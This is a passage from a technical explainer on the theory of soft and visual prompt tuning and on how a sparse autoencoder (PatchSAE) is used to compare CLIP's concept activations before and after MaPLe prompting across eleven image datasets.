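The first target was a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads. The optimal predictor for this coin always predicts 0.2, even after a run of heads. Ordinary flips are an inefficient way to make the network do this. After a prompt of six flips with one head, the network predicts 2/8 = 0.25, and four heads in a row would then raise the prediction to 6/12 = 0.5. After a prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads, it predicts 20/100 = 0.2, and the same four heads would raise the prediction only to 24/104 ≈ 0.23.

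In the experiment, the best prompt of six ordinary flips did not reach the optimum. A soft prompt, made of six trained vectors that need not correspond to any flip, reached the optimum in both types of network. The trained vectors put the network into an internal state that no six flips would produce. Genewein and colleagues trained the prompts on sequences of 50 flips, and the predictions were only slightly worse on sequences of up to 200.

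The second target was a mixture in which each sequence comes from either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, with equal probability. Soft prompts of six vectors improved the predictions, but neither they nor prompts of 25 vectors reached the optimum. Training all the weights reached it, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

If a coin is equally likely to have a 0.8 or 0.2 chance of heads, six heads in ten flips make the 0.8 coin 16 times as likely as the 0.2 coin, so the best prediction for the next flip is about a 0.76 chance of heads. A predictor that starts with all biases equally likely gives only 7/12 ≈ 0.58. Its probabilities over biases have a single peak after any series of flips, so no prompt made of flips can narrow the possibilities to exactly those two coins. The network could predict either coin well, but it had not learned to treat them as the only options.

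The theory does not cover soft prompts, because trained vectors are not flips. Soft prompts also fail on the mixture, but the evidence for this is experimental and comes from two small networks. Applied strictly to the digit transformers, the theory rules out a result that Petrov and colleagues observed. Their 40-layer transformer had never been trained on "sort up, then add 1", so an ideal predictor for its training data would give that task probability zero, yet a prefix brought accuracy to 93%. Trained prompts can evidently combine parts of a real network in ways that the ideal predictor does not describe.

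### Networks built to follow prompts

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For functions that map one sequence to another, the proof uses a transformer whose depth grows linearly with the sequence's length. The paper also gives bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision.

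Wang and colleagues prove a similar theorem. They round the inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and number those functions. Then they construct a transformer that reads a function's number from the prompt and applies that function to the input. Suppose each input and each output is a pair of numbers, each rounded to ten levels. There are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ functions, and a prompt needs 200 numbers with ten levels each to specify one. The prompt must be long enough to identify the function, and the weights must already be able to decode it.

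Other results also depend on suitable weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* (ICLR 2025) proves that there is a finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) allows much shorter prompts because its construction also replaces the activation function in the first layer of an eight-layer transformer.

Petrov and colleagues had already objected to such constructions in their 2023 paper. They built a transformer in which one trained vector could select any mapping from input tokens to output tokens. The vector worked as a lookup table with an answer for every input. They pointed out that transformers trained on ordinary text do not behave like this, and that someone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

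These theorems do not contradict the limit on a single layer. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) explains that the prompt achieves universality through the ability of attention to approximate smooth functions, not by changing the attention among the input tokens. The prompt tokens supply the content of the function, and the input determines how much attention each one gets.

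### Prompting a network that has learned nothing

Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that does not change too abruptly, given the right soft prompt. Earlier universality theorems relied on specially chosen weights. Hsu and Lai point out that training is not guaranteed to produce such weights, which makes those theorems seem irrelevant to real models.

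Their method stores examples of the function in the prompt. Suppose the function takes the value yᵢ at the point xᵢ. For each such example, Hsu and Lai construct one prompt token with two properties: the frozen weights turn it into the value yᵢ, and its attention score is higher the closer the input x is to xᵢ. These requirements are linear equations in the token's entries. If the token has at least two more entries than the input, random Gaussian weights allow a solution with probability 1. The prompt tokens' scores also include a large constant, so that the input pays almost no attention to itself. The layer's output is then approximately

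Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

This is a weighted average of the stored values in which nearby examples count most, and h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. For example, a prompt could store the function x² at the points 0, 1 and 2, with the values 0, 1 and 4. With h = 0.5 and an input of 1.2, the three weights are about 0.06, 0.92 and 0.28, and the output is about 1.62, compared with the correct value of 1.44. More stored points and a smaller h would bring the output closer.

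Reducing the error takes many more prompt tokens when the inputs vary in many dimensions. For functions of bounded slope, the average squared error with n prompt tokens falls as n^(−2/(2+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many tokens if d is 1, but about 2,000 times as many if d is 20.

Genewein and colleagues found a related effect by experiment, with a much shorter prompt. They trained only a soft prompt of six vectors for a one-layer transformer with random weights. The prompted transformer came close to the optimal predictions for coins of uniformly random bias, and fairly close for the mixture of two coins. Its predictions became much worse after 50 flips, the length of the sequences used to train the prompt. Prefixes of ordinary flips and the other types of prefix had little effect.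 Soft prompts also had little effect on an untrained LSTM.

The difference may arise because attention computes averages even without training. An attention head that gives all past flips similar scores outputs the average of their values, which depends on the fraction that landed heads. The prompt then only has to make the rest of the random network turn that fraction into a prediction. An LSTM has no built-in step that averages over all its past inputs.

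Although Petrov and colleagues suggest that a model probably lacks a necessary skill if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the results above undermine the reverse inference, that if prompting succeeds, the model learned the necessary skills in pretraining. An untrained transformer has learned nothing, so when prompting it succeeds, the success must come from the prompt and the architecture. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the prompt contains the examples that define the function. In the coin experiment, the fraction of heads may already have been present in the activations, but the network did not use it for prediction before the prompt.

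The same could happen in a pretrained model. Some direction in its activations might carry information about the image only because of how attention mixes patches, and later layers might not use it until a prompt makes them respond to it. This would count as a new concept, even though the prompt did not create the information. Saying that prompts "elicit" what is in the model leaves it unclear whether the model had learned to use the concept or merely contained the information.

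The experiment does not show how often this happens. Predicting coin flips takes little more than a running count, so the result does not suggest that a prompt could make an untrained ViT recognise birds. One way to test how much pretraining contributes would be to train the same prompts on an untrained copy of the model and compare the accuracies.

### From sequences to image models

The conflict over shared tokens and Hsu and Lai's construction depend only on the attention formula, so they also apply to ViTs, which use the same formula. Wang and colleagues also prove their universality theorem for a transformer that computes all its outputs in one pass, as a ViT does. But the theorem is about a specially built network, so it does not establish what CLIP can do.

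The Bayesian account carries over less well to CLIP, because it applies to a network that has learned to infer its task from earlier items in a sequence. CLIP's image encoder processes one image at a time and learned to match it with a caption, so its training did not teach it to treat extra tokens as evidence about a task. "Positive probability in pretraining" therefore has no exact counterpart for CLIP. Prompts may plausibly adapt CLIP to a task more easily when the task's concepts also helped it match images with captions, but Genewein and colleagues' argument does not establish this.

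The experiments on digits are only suggestive because Petrov and colleagues analysed a prefix that the input cannot alter, whereas prompt tokens in VPT-Shallow take in information from the image. Visual prompts might therefore succeed where a prefix failed, but they might equally fail on image tasks for reasons that do not arise with short sequences of digits.

Even if a suitable prompt exists for an image model, it may be longer than the prompts developers use. In Hsu and Lai's construction, a head with two prompt tokens, as in MaPLe, can store only two examples. A larger VPT prompt has 50 tokens per layer and can store 50 examples, which is still very few for a function on images. The gains from either method are therefore unlikely to come from storing a task in the prompt. Most of the effect of such small prompts must come from what the frozen layers do with them.

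Finding the right prompt can also be hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt of ordinary tokens, within a reasonable length, is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Visual prompts avoid this search over discrete tokens because developers adjust their numbers gradually, but this may not find the best prompt either.

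Yu and colleagues also showed that the number of examples needed for a prompt to work on new data grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Their proof covers only ordinary tokens, but if trained vectors behave similarly, the long prompts in the universality theorems would need far more labelled images than the 16 per class that CoOp used.

The training process probably favours existing concepts as well. Gradient descent makes whichever small changes reduce the error fastest. In a model like CLIP, where many useful concepts already affect the output, strengthening one of them can improve predictions immediately. A signal in an unused direction helps only if the frozen later layers respond to it usefully. This would lead prompts to reweight concepts even where they could create new ones. That is a conjecture about training, and theorems about what prompts can express neither support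 it nor rule it out.

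## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into a list of concepts

To check whether prompts reweight a model's existing concepts, researchers need a list of the concepts in its activations. The simplest candidates are the individual numbers in each activation vector, often called neurons.

### Why single neurons make a poor list

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons that fire for both mobile phones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so different concepts must share the same activations (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, 2026).

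Suppose a model has only two neurons but represents three concepts: fur along the direction (1, 0), grass along (0, 1) and stripes along (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron fires for both fur and stripes, and the second for both grass and stripes, so neither has one meaning. The activation (3, 4) could be stripes at strength 5, or fur at strength 3 and grass at strength 4. If images usually contain few of the concepts a model represents, stripes alone is the better guess. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) likewise describes each activation using few concepts, but it chooses them from thousands of directions.

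### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. For the activation vector z of one token, the encoder computes a strength for each latent s:

hₛ = max(0, eₛ · (z − b) + cₛ)

Here eₛ is a vector of trained weights with the same length as z, cₛ is a trained number, and b is a trained vector that centres the activations. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or active with a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

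ẑ = b + Σₛ hₛ dₛ

The vector dₛ is the direction of latent s, and all these directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the offsets to minimise

‖ẑ − z‖² + β Σₛ hₛ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths and multiplies the sum by a constant β. In the example above, both readings of (3, 4) reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is 5β for stripes alone and 7β for fur and grass, so stripes alone gives the lower loss.

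The encoder can suppress the other reading because its weights can differ from the decoder's directions. When b and c are zero, encoder weights of (1, −0.75) for fur give a strength of 5 for the activation (5, 0) and 3 − 3 = 0 for (3, 4).

This preference can also produce mistakes. If an image did contain fur and grass in those amounts, the SAE would still list stripes. The loss also doesn't measure whether latents match human concepts, so a low loss shows only that the SAE describes the activations accurately with few latents.

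Lim and colleagues varied β on the class tokens of a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and got these averages:

| β | Mean squared error | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000 | 17,571 |
| 0.00008 | 0.0026 | 29 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0069 | 6 |

Without the penalty, the reconstruction is nearly perfect, but a list of 17,571 active latents explains little. Lim and colleagues chose the middle value for their main SAE, PatchSAE.

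### PatchSAE on CLIP

Many SAEs for vision models use one vector per image, but PatchSAE uses every token so that it can also show where in the image a latent fires. Its input is the residual stream after layer 11 of 12 in a frozen ViT-B/16. The same encoder processes each of the 197 tokens separately and maps its 768 numbers to 49,152 latents, 64 times as many. The SAE's two weight matrices have about 75 million parameters, nearly as many as the ViT.

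Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on 2,621,440 samples from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They also trained SAEs on three earlier layers with the same settings.

| Layer | Mean squared error | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0005 | 243 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 299 |
| 8 | 0.0010 | 182 |
| 11 | 0.0025 | 149 |

At layer 11, an average token activates about 0.3% of the dictionary. The error is five times as large there as at layer 2, but this does not show that later layers are harder to describe, because absolute error also grows with the size of the activations.

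The latents also responded to different features at different layers. For a patch from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top latents at layer 11 represented the bridge itself, while those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The top latents at layer 2 were harder to interpret and fired mainly at the chosen patch.

To check what the reconstruction loses, Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's original activations with PatchSAE's output. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the latents keep most of the information CLIP uses for this task but lose some of it.

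The choice of layer also limits what PatchSAE can show about prompts. Chatzoudis and colleagues object that SAEs work on individual layers and miss how information changes from one layer to the next. PatchSAE can show changes a prompt makes in the first 11 layers only as different strengths at layer 11. It cannot show remapping in layer 12 or the class vectors, which has to be inferred from the predictions.

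### How a latent gets its meaning

After training, each latent is identified only by a number. To interpret one, Lim and colleagues average its strength over the patches of each image and collect the images with the highest averages, which they call reference images. If these images all contain a dog's nose, for example, the latent presumably stands for dogs' noses. Some latents respond to written words. One fires for images that contain the word "milk", and others respond to both pictures and text for "tooth" or "Christmas".

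Lim and colleagues also compute each latent's label entropy, which measures how widely its activity is spread over ImageNet's classes. If pᵢ is the share of the latent's total strength that comes from class i, the entropy is

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if all the activity comes from one class, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it comes equally from two. A latent with low entropy often stands for a specific class, while one with high entropy may stand for a visual style that many classes share.

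High entropy can also mean that a latent has no clear meaning. Lim and colleagues plotted how often each latent fires against its average strength and saw two large clusters. In one, latents fire rarely and weakly, and many of those with high entropy were uninterpretable. The other, where latents fire often and strongly, contained more of the interpretable latents. The 49,152 latents are therefore candidate concepts, and it is unknown how many are actual concepts.

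*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found similar ambiguity in SAEs for another CLIP model, ViT-B/32. It compared trained latents that fire less than 0.1% of the time with those of SAEs with random weights. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many at layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous, so the trained latents were not always clearly different from the random ones.

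Even clear reference images can suggest the wrong name for a latent, because they depend on which images researchers search. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a "Brazil" latent in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. They found a latent that fired on their pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

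### From patches to totals

To compare models class by class, Lim and colleagues count the patches in which each latent is active, meaning its strength is above 0.2. The count for one image is the latent's image total. Its class total is the sum over the images of a class, and its dataset total is the sum over all images.

The following invented class has two images of four patches each.

| | Strengths in image 1 | Strengths in image 2 | Image totals | Class total | Sum of strengths |
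|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.9, 0, 0, 0.3 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3.20 |
| Latent B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.21 | 0.3, 0, 0.15, 0.22 | 4 and 2 | 6 | 1.68 |

Latent B has twice the class total of latent A, but only about half the summed strength. The count favours latents that respond weakly over large areas over those that respond strongly to a small detail. A large change in activation can also leave the total unchanged, while a small one can raise it. If every strength of latent A doubled, its total would still be 3, but latent B's total would rise to 7 if its strength of 0.15 increased to 0.21.

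The threshold of 0.2 is also high for this SAE. At layer 11, each token has about 149 active latents, and their strengths add up to 28.3 on average, or about 0.19 per latent. A cutoff this close to the average probably excludes many latents that contribute to the reconstruction.

Finally, the class token has little effect on the count, even though CLIP computes the image vector from it. The class token can add at most 1 to an image total, while the patches can add 196. A latent that changed only in the class token could affect the prediction directly but hardly alter the count.

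### Latents on other datasets

Using PatchSAE to compare models on other tasks also assumes that its latents keep their meanings outside ImageNet. To check this, Lim and colleagues collected new reference images from four other datasets, covering flowers, pets, food and everyday objects. The new images for a "Christmas" latent again showed Christmas objects and decorations. A latent for hockey and skating had low average strength on the flower and pet datasets, where its reference images had no clear theme. Its average strength was higher on the food dataset, where the top images included one with a hockey game in the background.

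These examples make it plausible that many latents transfer when their concept occurs in the new dataset, but they don't show what share do. All four datasets also consist largely of ordinary photographs.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested transfer with numbers. They trained SAEs on ImageNet activations, then trained one linear classifier on the latents and another on the original activations. Both classifiers had to recognise ImageNet's classes in other kinds of images. These were the accuracies for CLIP:

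| Test images | Original activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 70.16% | 72.54% |
| Sketches | 53.50% | 53.83% |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 42.07% | 39.56% |
| Artistic renditions | 57.54% | 55.77% |

The differences are small, so the latents kept most of the information about these classes when the style changed. But the test does not cover new classes, and classification can be accurate even if some latents change meaning.

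An SAE can also fail to transfer to a new dataset. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) strengthened the active latents of SAEs on CLIP to improve zero-shot classification. When an SAE reconstructed the new dataset's activations poorly, its latents could become unreliable and strengthening them could reduce accuracy, so the method uses the original CLIP in those cases. Checking reconstruction quality would also be useful before interpreting PatchSAE's latents on images that differ greatly from ImageNet's.

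### How far to trust latents as concepts

There is good evidence that SAE latents match recognisable concepts more often than neurons do. Olson and colleagues tested whether latents match groups of classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet group containing all the classes that activate it, and calculated what share of the group's classes activate it. In DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents covered more than 99% of their group, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 neurons. Those 479 included latents for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. Only about 0.1% of latents passed, but the test covers only categories of objects, so a good latent for a colour or texture would fail.

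*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* instead measured how similar a unit's images are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. The best neurons in the tested layers of CLIP scored 0.01, while the best latents of one common type of SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The best latents scored at least 0.57 even when the SAE had no more latents than the layer had neurons, so the larger number of candidates does not explain the gap. When people chose the more uniform of two sets of images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

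Part of the gap may come from the score rescaling each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. A latent is at zero for most images, but an ordinary neuron is rarely at its minimum, so nearly every image gets some weight in the neuron's score.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) found a more serious problem with this score. Its average over all latents hardly differed between trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The score was designed for single units, so it may still help in choosing between units, but a high average is weak evidence that an SAE has learned concepts.

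In their own test, Klotz and colleagues used bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as breast pattern. For each attribute, they looked for the latents whose activity best matched the labels. This measure did separate trained from untrained SAEs. Groups of up to three latents matched the attributes better than single latents, because an SAE can split one concept among several latents. A striped belly, for example, might activate one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

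Even so, linear classifiers trained on the same CLIP activations matched the attributes much better than the latents did. The model can therefore have a direction for an attribute even when the dictionary has no separate latent for it.

Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off accordingly. For one type of SAE trained on the birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded to the edits much worse, so some latents evidently coincided with an attribute without detecting it. The dictionaries ranged in size from 128 to 4,096, and those of moderate size did best. PatchSAE's dictionary is 12 times the size of the largest of these, but it also had to describe patches from far more varied images, so the result does not show that PatchSAE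 is too large.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs that, like PatchSAE, work on patches. A language model received descriptions of patches from five images and a latent's strength in each, and proposed a concept. It then used that concept to predict the latent's strengths in ten other images. The average correlation between the predicted and true strengths ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the SAEs, although all of them reconstructed the activations well. Common measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score and mostly did not correlate with one another.

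These low scores do not apply directly to PatchSAE because they come from tests on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary ViT. The SAEs closest to PatchSAE in design also had about half their latents active at once, compared with 0.3% in PatchSAE. Chiaburu and colleagues caution that a low score may not mean the latents are poor, since converting patches into text loses visual detail. In their survey of 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but the survey had only two latents and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.87.

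The location where a latent fires can also be misleading. ViTs often use a few patch tokens, usually in uninformative areas such as the background, to store information about the whole image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped images twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared the region the crops shared. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to these storage patches moved by about 5.4 patch widths on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. Most latents stayed near the same image content, but some moved unpredictably. If such a latent fires on a patch of sky, its concept may not be in the sky, and the number of patches it covers may not reflect the size of anything in the image.

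The most direct way to test a latent's role is to change its strength and observe the output. Stevens and colleagues did this with latents for bird markings, and the model's choice of species changed as they predicted. But *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10–15% of latents in CLIP could steer the output by the paper's measures, about the same share as for neurons. SAEs still provided thousands more steerable units because they have many more latents than the model has neurons. A latent that fires for a class may therefore have little effect on the prediction, even if its reference images are easy to interpret.

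## Which concepts fire before and after prompting

Lim and colleagues compared the original CLIP with the same model using MaPLe's prompts. Since prompting doesn't change the model's weights, they used one PatchSAE, trained on the original model, for both. Each latent therefore has the same direction in both models, so a difference in its class total comes from a difference in the activations.

The comparison covers 11 datasets of photographs, textures, human actions and satellite images. Khattak and colleagues had trained the prompts on 16 images from each base class and released them. Lim's team computed every latent's class total with each of the two image encoders.

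### Sorting the latents into groups

For each class, they plotted every latent as a point, with its total for that class in CLIP on one axis and in the prompted model on the other. Latents that fire equally often in both models lie on the diagonal.

Two cut-offs divide the plot. The upper one is the total a latent needs to rank in the top 50, and the lower one is the total for the top 100. They come from the union of the two models' top latents, which suggests the same two values apply to both models. A latent is "high" if it is above the upper cut-off in both models, "high-to-low" if it falls from above the upper cut-off to below the lower one, and "low-to-high" if it does the reverse.

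In this invented example, the cut-offs are 300 and 120 patches:

| | Class total in CLIP | Class total with prompts | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 900 | 870 | High |
| Latent B | 350 | 90 | High-to-low |
| Latent C | 110 | 310 | Low-to-high |
| Latent D | 130 | 800 | None |

Latent D changes most but belongs to no group, because it started between the cut-offs. Latent C counts as low-to-high although it already fired in 110 patches. The top 100 latents are only 0.2% of the dictionary's 49,152, so a latent below the lower cut-off may still fire regularly. A low-to-high latent therefore only roughly matches a recruited concept, which does not fire for the class at all before adaptation.

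### The counts

The table shows the average counts per base class for eight of the datasets, and the accuracy on those classes. The last column is the improvement rate, which is explained below.

| Dataset | High | High-to-low | Low-to-high | CLIP accuracy | Accuracy with prompts | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% | 72.69% |
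| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92.57% | 97.49% | 66.22% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% | 53.08% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% | 47.03% |
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.41% | 92.04% | 45.44% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.85% | 87.26% | 15.91% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.72% | 31.19% | 12.10% |
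| StanfordCars (car models) | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 53.45% | 56.16% | 5.82% |

The average low-to-high count is 0.24 or less on nine of the 11 datasets. On Flowers102, it is about one latent per hundred classes. So the latents that fire most for a class are nearly the same before and after prompting. Totals over whole datasets also correlate highly between the two models, though less so on EuroSAT.

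Lim and colleagues describe the counts as normalised but do not explain how. Two models with identical top latents should share about 50 of them, yet the largest count is 11.25, so the values are not counts out of 50, though they can still be compared with one another.

Low-to-high latents make up 37% of the combined high and low-to-high counts for EuroSAT, 16% for DTD, 2% for OxfordPets and 0.1% for Flowers102. The normalisation does not affect these shares if it is the same for every group.

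### Large gains with almost no recruited latents

Gains in accuracy are hard to compare when the starting points differ. Caltech101 rose by less than five percentage points, but CLIP already got 92.57% right, so no dataset could have gained much from there. The improvement rate allows for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

improvement rate = (accuracy with prompts − CLIP accuracy) / (100 − CLIP accuracy)

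For EuroSAT, the gain is 73.07 − 42.61 = 30.46 points out of a possible 100 − 42.61 = 57.39. The rate is 30.46 / 57.39 = 53.08%, so the prompts removed slightly more than half of CLIP's errors.

Across all 11 datasets, the improvement rate correlates only weakly with the number of low-to-high latents (0.28). Flowers102 and Caltech101 have the two highest rates but almost no low-to-high latents. EuroSAT has by far the most of these latents but only the third-highest rate.

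The result depends partly on how one measures the gain. In percentage points, the largest gains were 31.75 on Flowers102, 30.46 on EuroSAT and 22.05 on DTD. EuroSAT and DTD also have the most low-to-high latents. The correlation between the number of these latents and the gain in points is 0.63, but it is slightly negative without those two datasets.

The accuracies are also uncertain. Lim and colleagues measured them again using the released prompts, and several differ widely from those that Khattak and colleagues had published. The published accuracies give quite different improvement rates:

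| Dataset | Low-to-high count | Rate from the new measurements | Published accuracies, CLIP and prompted | Rate from the published accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 0.01 | 72.69% | 72.08% and 95.92% | 85.4% |
| Caltech101 | 0.00 | 66.22% | 96.84% and 97.74% | 28.5% |
| EuroSAT | 4.10 | 53.08% | 56.48% and 94.07% | 86.4% |
| DTD | 1.68 | 47.03% | 53.24% and 80.36% | 58.0% |

Part of the difference may come from the sentences used for CLIP. Khattak's team used sentences written for each dataset, while Lim's team used general ones written for ImageNet. This does not obviously explain why the prompted model reached 94.07% on EuroSAT in one paper and 73.07% in the other.

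With the published accuracies, EuroSAT has the highest rate, Caltech101 ranks much lower, and the correlation with the low-to-high count rises to 0.62. Caltech101 is therefore weak evidence. Flowers102 is much stronger evidence because its top latents hardly changed, yet its gain is large by either measure in both papers. So a prompt can greatly improve accuracy without recruiting concepts, though recruitment may contribute to the gain on some datasets.

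Prompts can also recruit latents without improving accuracy much. On DTD's novel classes, which the prompts were not trained on, the low-to-high count was 2.02, higher than on the base classes, but accuracy rose by only about two points. The prompts seem to make some latents fire more on textures in general, whether or not this helps distinguish the classes.

### EuroSAT and DTD

EuroSAT is the clearest exception to the pattern. More than a third of the latents in its high and low-to-high groups were low before prompting. The dataset has only ten classes, so the base-class average covers just five, and one or two unusual classes could change it considerably.

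Lim and colleagues looked for EuroSAT classes that CLIP often got wrong and the prompted model often got right. They chose class 2, which their conference slides identify as herbaceous vegetation, and examined the images that activated latents in each group:

| Group | What the latents appeared to represent |
|---|---|
| High | The task in general, such as satellite images or photographs from aeroplanes |
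| Low-to-high | Features specific to the class |
| High-to-low | Features irrelevant to the classes |

On this account, CLIP already detected that these were aerial images. The prompts strengthened its response to features that identify the type of land and weakened its response to some unhelpful ones. This is an activation change, as in the earlier example of furrows.

In the slides, Lim and colleagues also report a correlation between the latents' class totals before and after prompting of 0.82 for herbaceous vegetation and 0.99 for king protea, a class in Flowers102. Even the lower figure indicates considerable overlap. But a correlation can be high when a few latents important to the class change a lot, and it would be 1 if the prompts doubled every total.

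The case study has several weaknesses. The team chose the class because its accuracy had improved, and judged the latents by looking at images. The accuracies they report for the class, 42.61% before prompting and 73.07% after, are the same as those for all the base classes together, so the improvement in this class is uncertain. They also did not show that the low-to-high latents caused the improvement. That would require suppressing those latents in the prompted model and checking whether its new correct answers disappeared.

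Lim and colleagues treat the case study as a positive first sign that adaptation can activate additional latents related to a class, but they leave the possibility of improved perception to future work. Their main conclusion, that most of the gain comes from new connections between existing concepts and classes, is therefore less secure for EuroSAT than for the other datasets. Yet in the main text they use a EuroSAT class to illustrate such connections, because its latents fired in similar patterns in both models while the predictions differed. Additional active latents and new connections may well both contribute to the gain on this dataset.

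DTD's low-to-high count of 1.68 lies between EuroSAT's and those of the other datasets. It is seven times that of OxfordPets, the next highest. Lim and colleagues show examples of DTD's latents in each group but do not analyse their effect on the predictions, so the cause of the higher count is unclear.

### Why these latents are recruited and not shown to be new

Lim and colleagues write in their conclusion that adaptation "suppressed or newly introduced" a "non-negligible number of concepts" on EuroSAT. The slide on herbaceous vegetation is captioned "Adaptation introduces new concepts". The counts don't support wording this strong.

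Every latent in the comparison comes from a dictionary that PatchSAE learned from the original CLIP's activations on ImageNet. A low-to-high latent with clear ImageNet reference images therefore fired for those images before prompting. After prompting, it fires much more for a EuroSAT class. The model already had the concept, so prompting at most recruited it for that class.

Some low-to-high latents may not be meaningfully recruited either. A prompt that adds a small bias across the whole image can lift a latent just over the 0.2 threshold in many patches, which greatly raises the latent's total even though its activations have barely changed. It would be useful to know how much the strengths of EuroSAT's low-to-high latents rose, as well as how many patches crossed the threshold.

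Closely related latents can cause a similar problem. An SAE may split one concept among several latents, as Klotz and colleagues found with bird photographs. If the prompt shifts activity from one latent for grassy texture to another, the first may count as high-to-low and the second as low-to-high, even though the model is still responding to the same feature.

The counts can also understate change, because they miss any increase in patches where a latent is already active. A count near zero means that few latents moved from one extreme to the other, but many smaller activation changes could still have occurred. On Flowers102, such changes might help later parts of the model separate similar species, even though the list of top latents stays the same.

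### The same method applied to class vectors

If visual concepts change so little, much of the adaptation may happen on the text side, where prompts alter the class vectors. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) examines this with a similar comparison on the same 11 datasets, using CoOp, which has prompts only in the text encoder.

Their dictionary consists of 10,000 common words from image captions, each represented by its CLIP text vector. They approximated each class vector as a sum of word vectors with non-negative coefficients, using a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. They did this before and after training the prompt and ranked the words by their coefficients. Words in the top 10 both times count as high. Words that fall from the top 10 to below rank 100 count as high-to-low, and words that make the opposite move count as low-to-high.

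| | High | High-to-low | Low-to-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| DTD | 0.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| OxfordPets | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Average of 11 datasets | 1.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

On average, only 1.6 of the top ten words were still in the top ten after training. For the EuroSAT class "annual crop land", the words "farmland" and "crops" fell out of the top 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. Class vectors evidently can change a great deal, which fits the view that prompting connects existing visual concepts to classes in new ways.

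The two sets of counts are not directly comparable. Kamiya's team used a different prompt method and a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, which is not a transformer. Their word lists are also less stable than PatchSAE's latents. PatchSAE's encoder always gives the same latents for the same activation, but many words have similar vectors, so a slight change in a class vector can replace one word with another. It took about 450 words to approximate a learned class vector closely, so the top ten may represent it poorly. Kamiya and colleagues caution that when a word crosses a cut-off, this does not imply that the model has suppressed or acquired a concept. The same caution applies to the latents in EuroSAT's low-to-high group.

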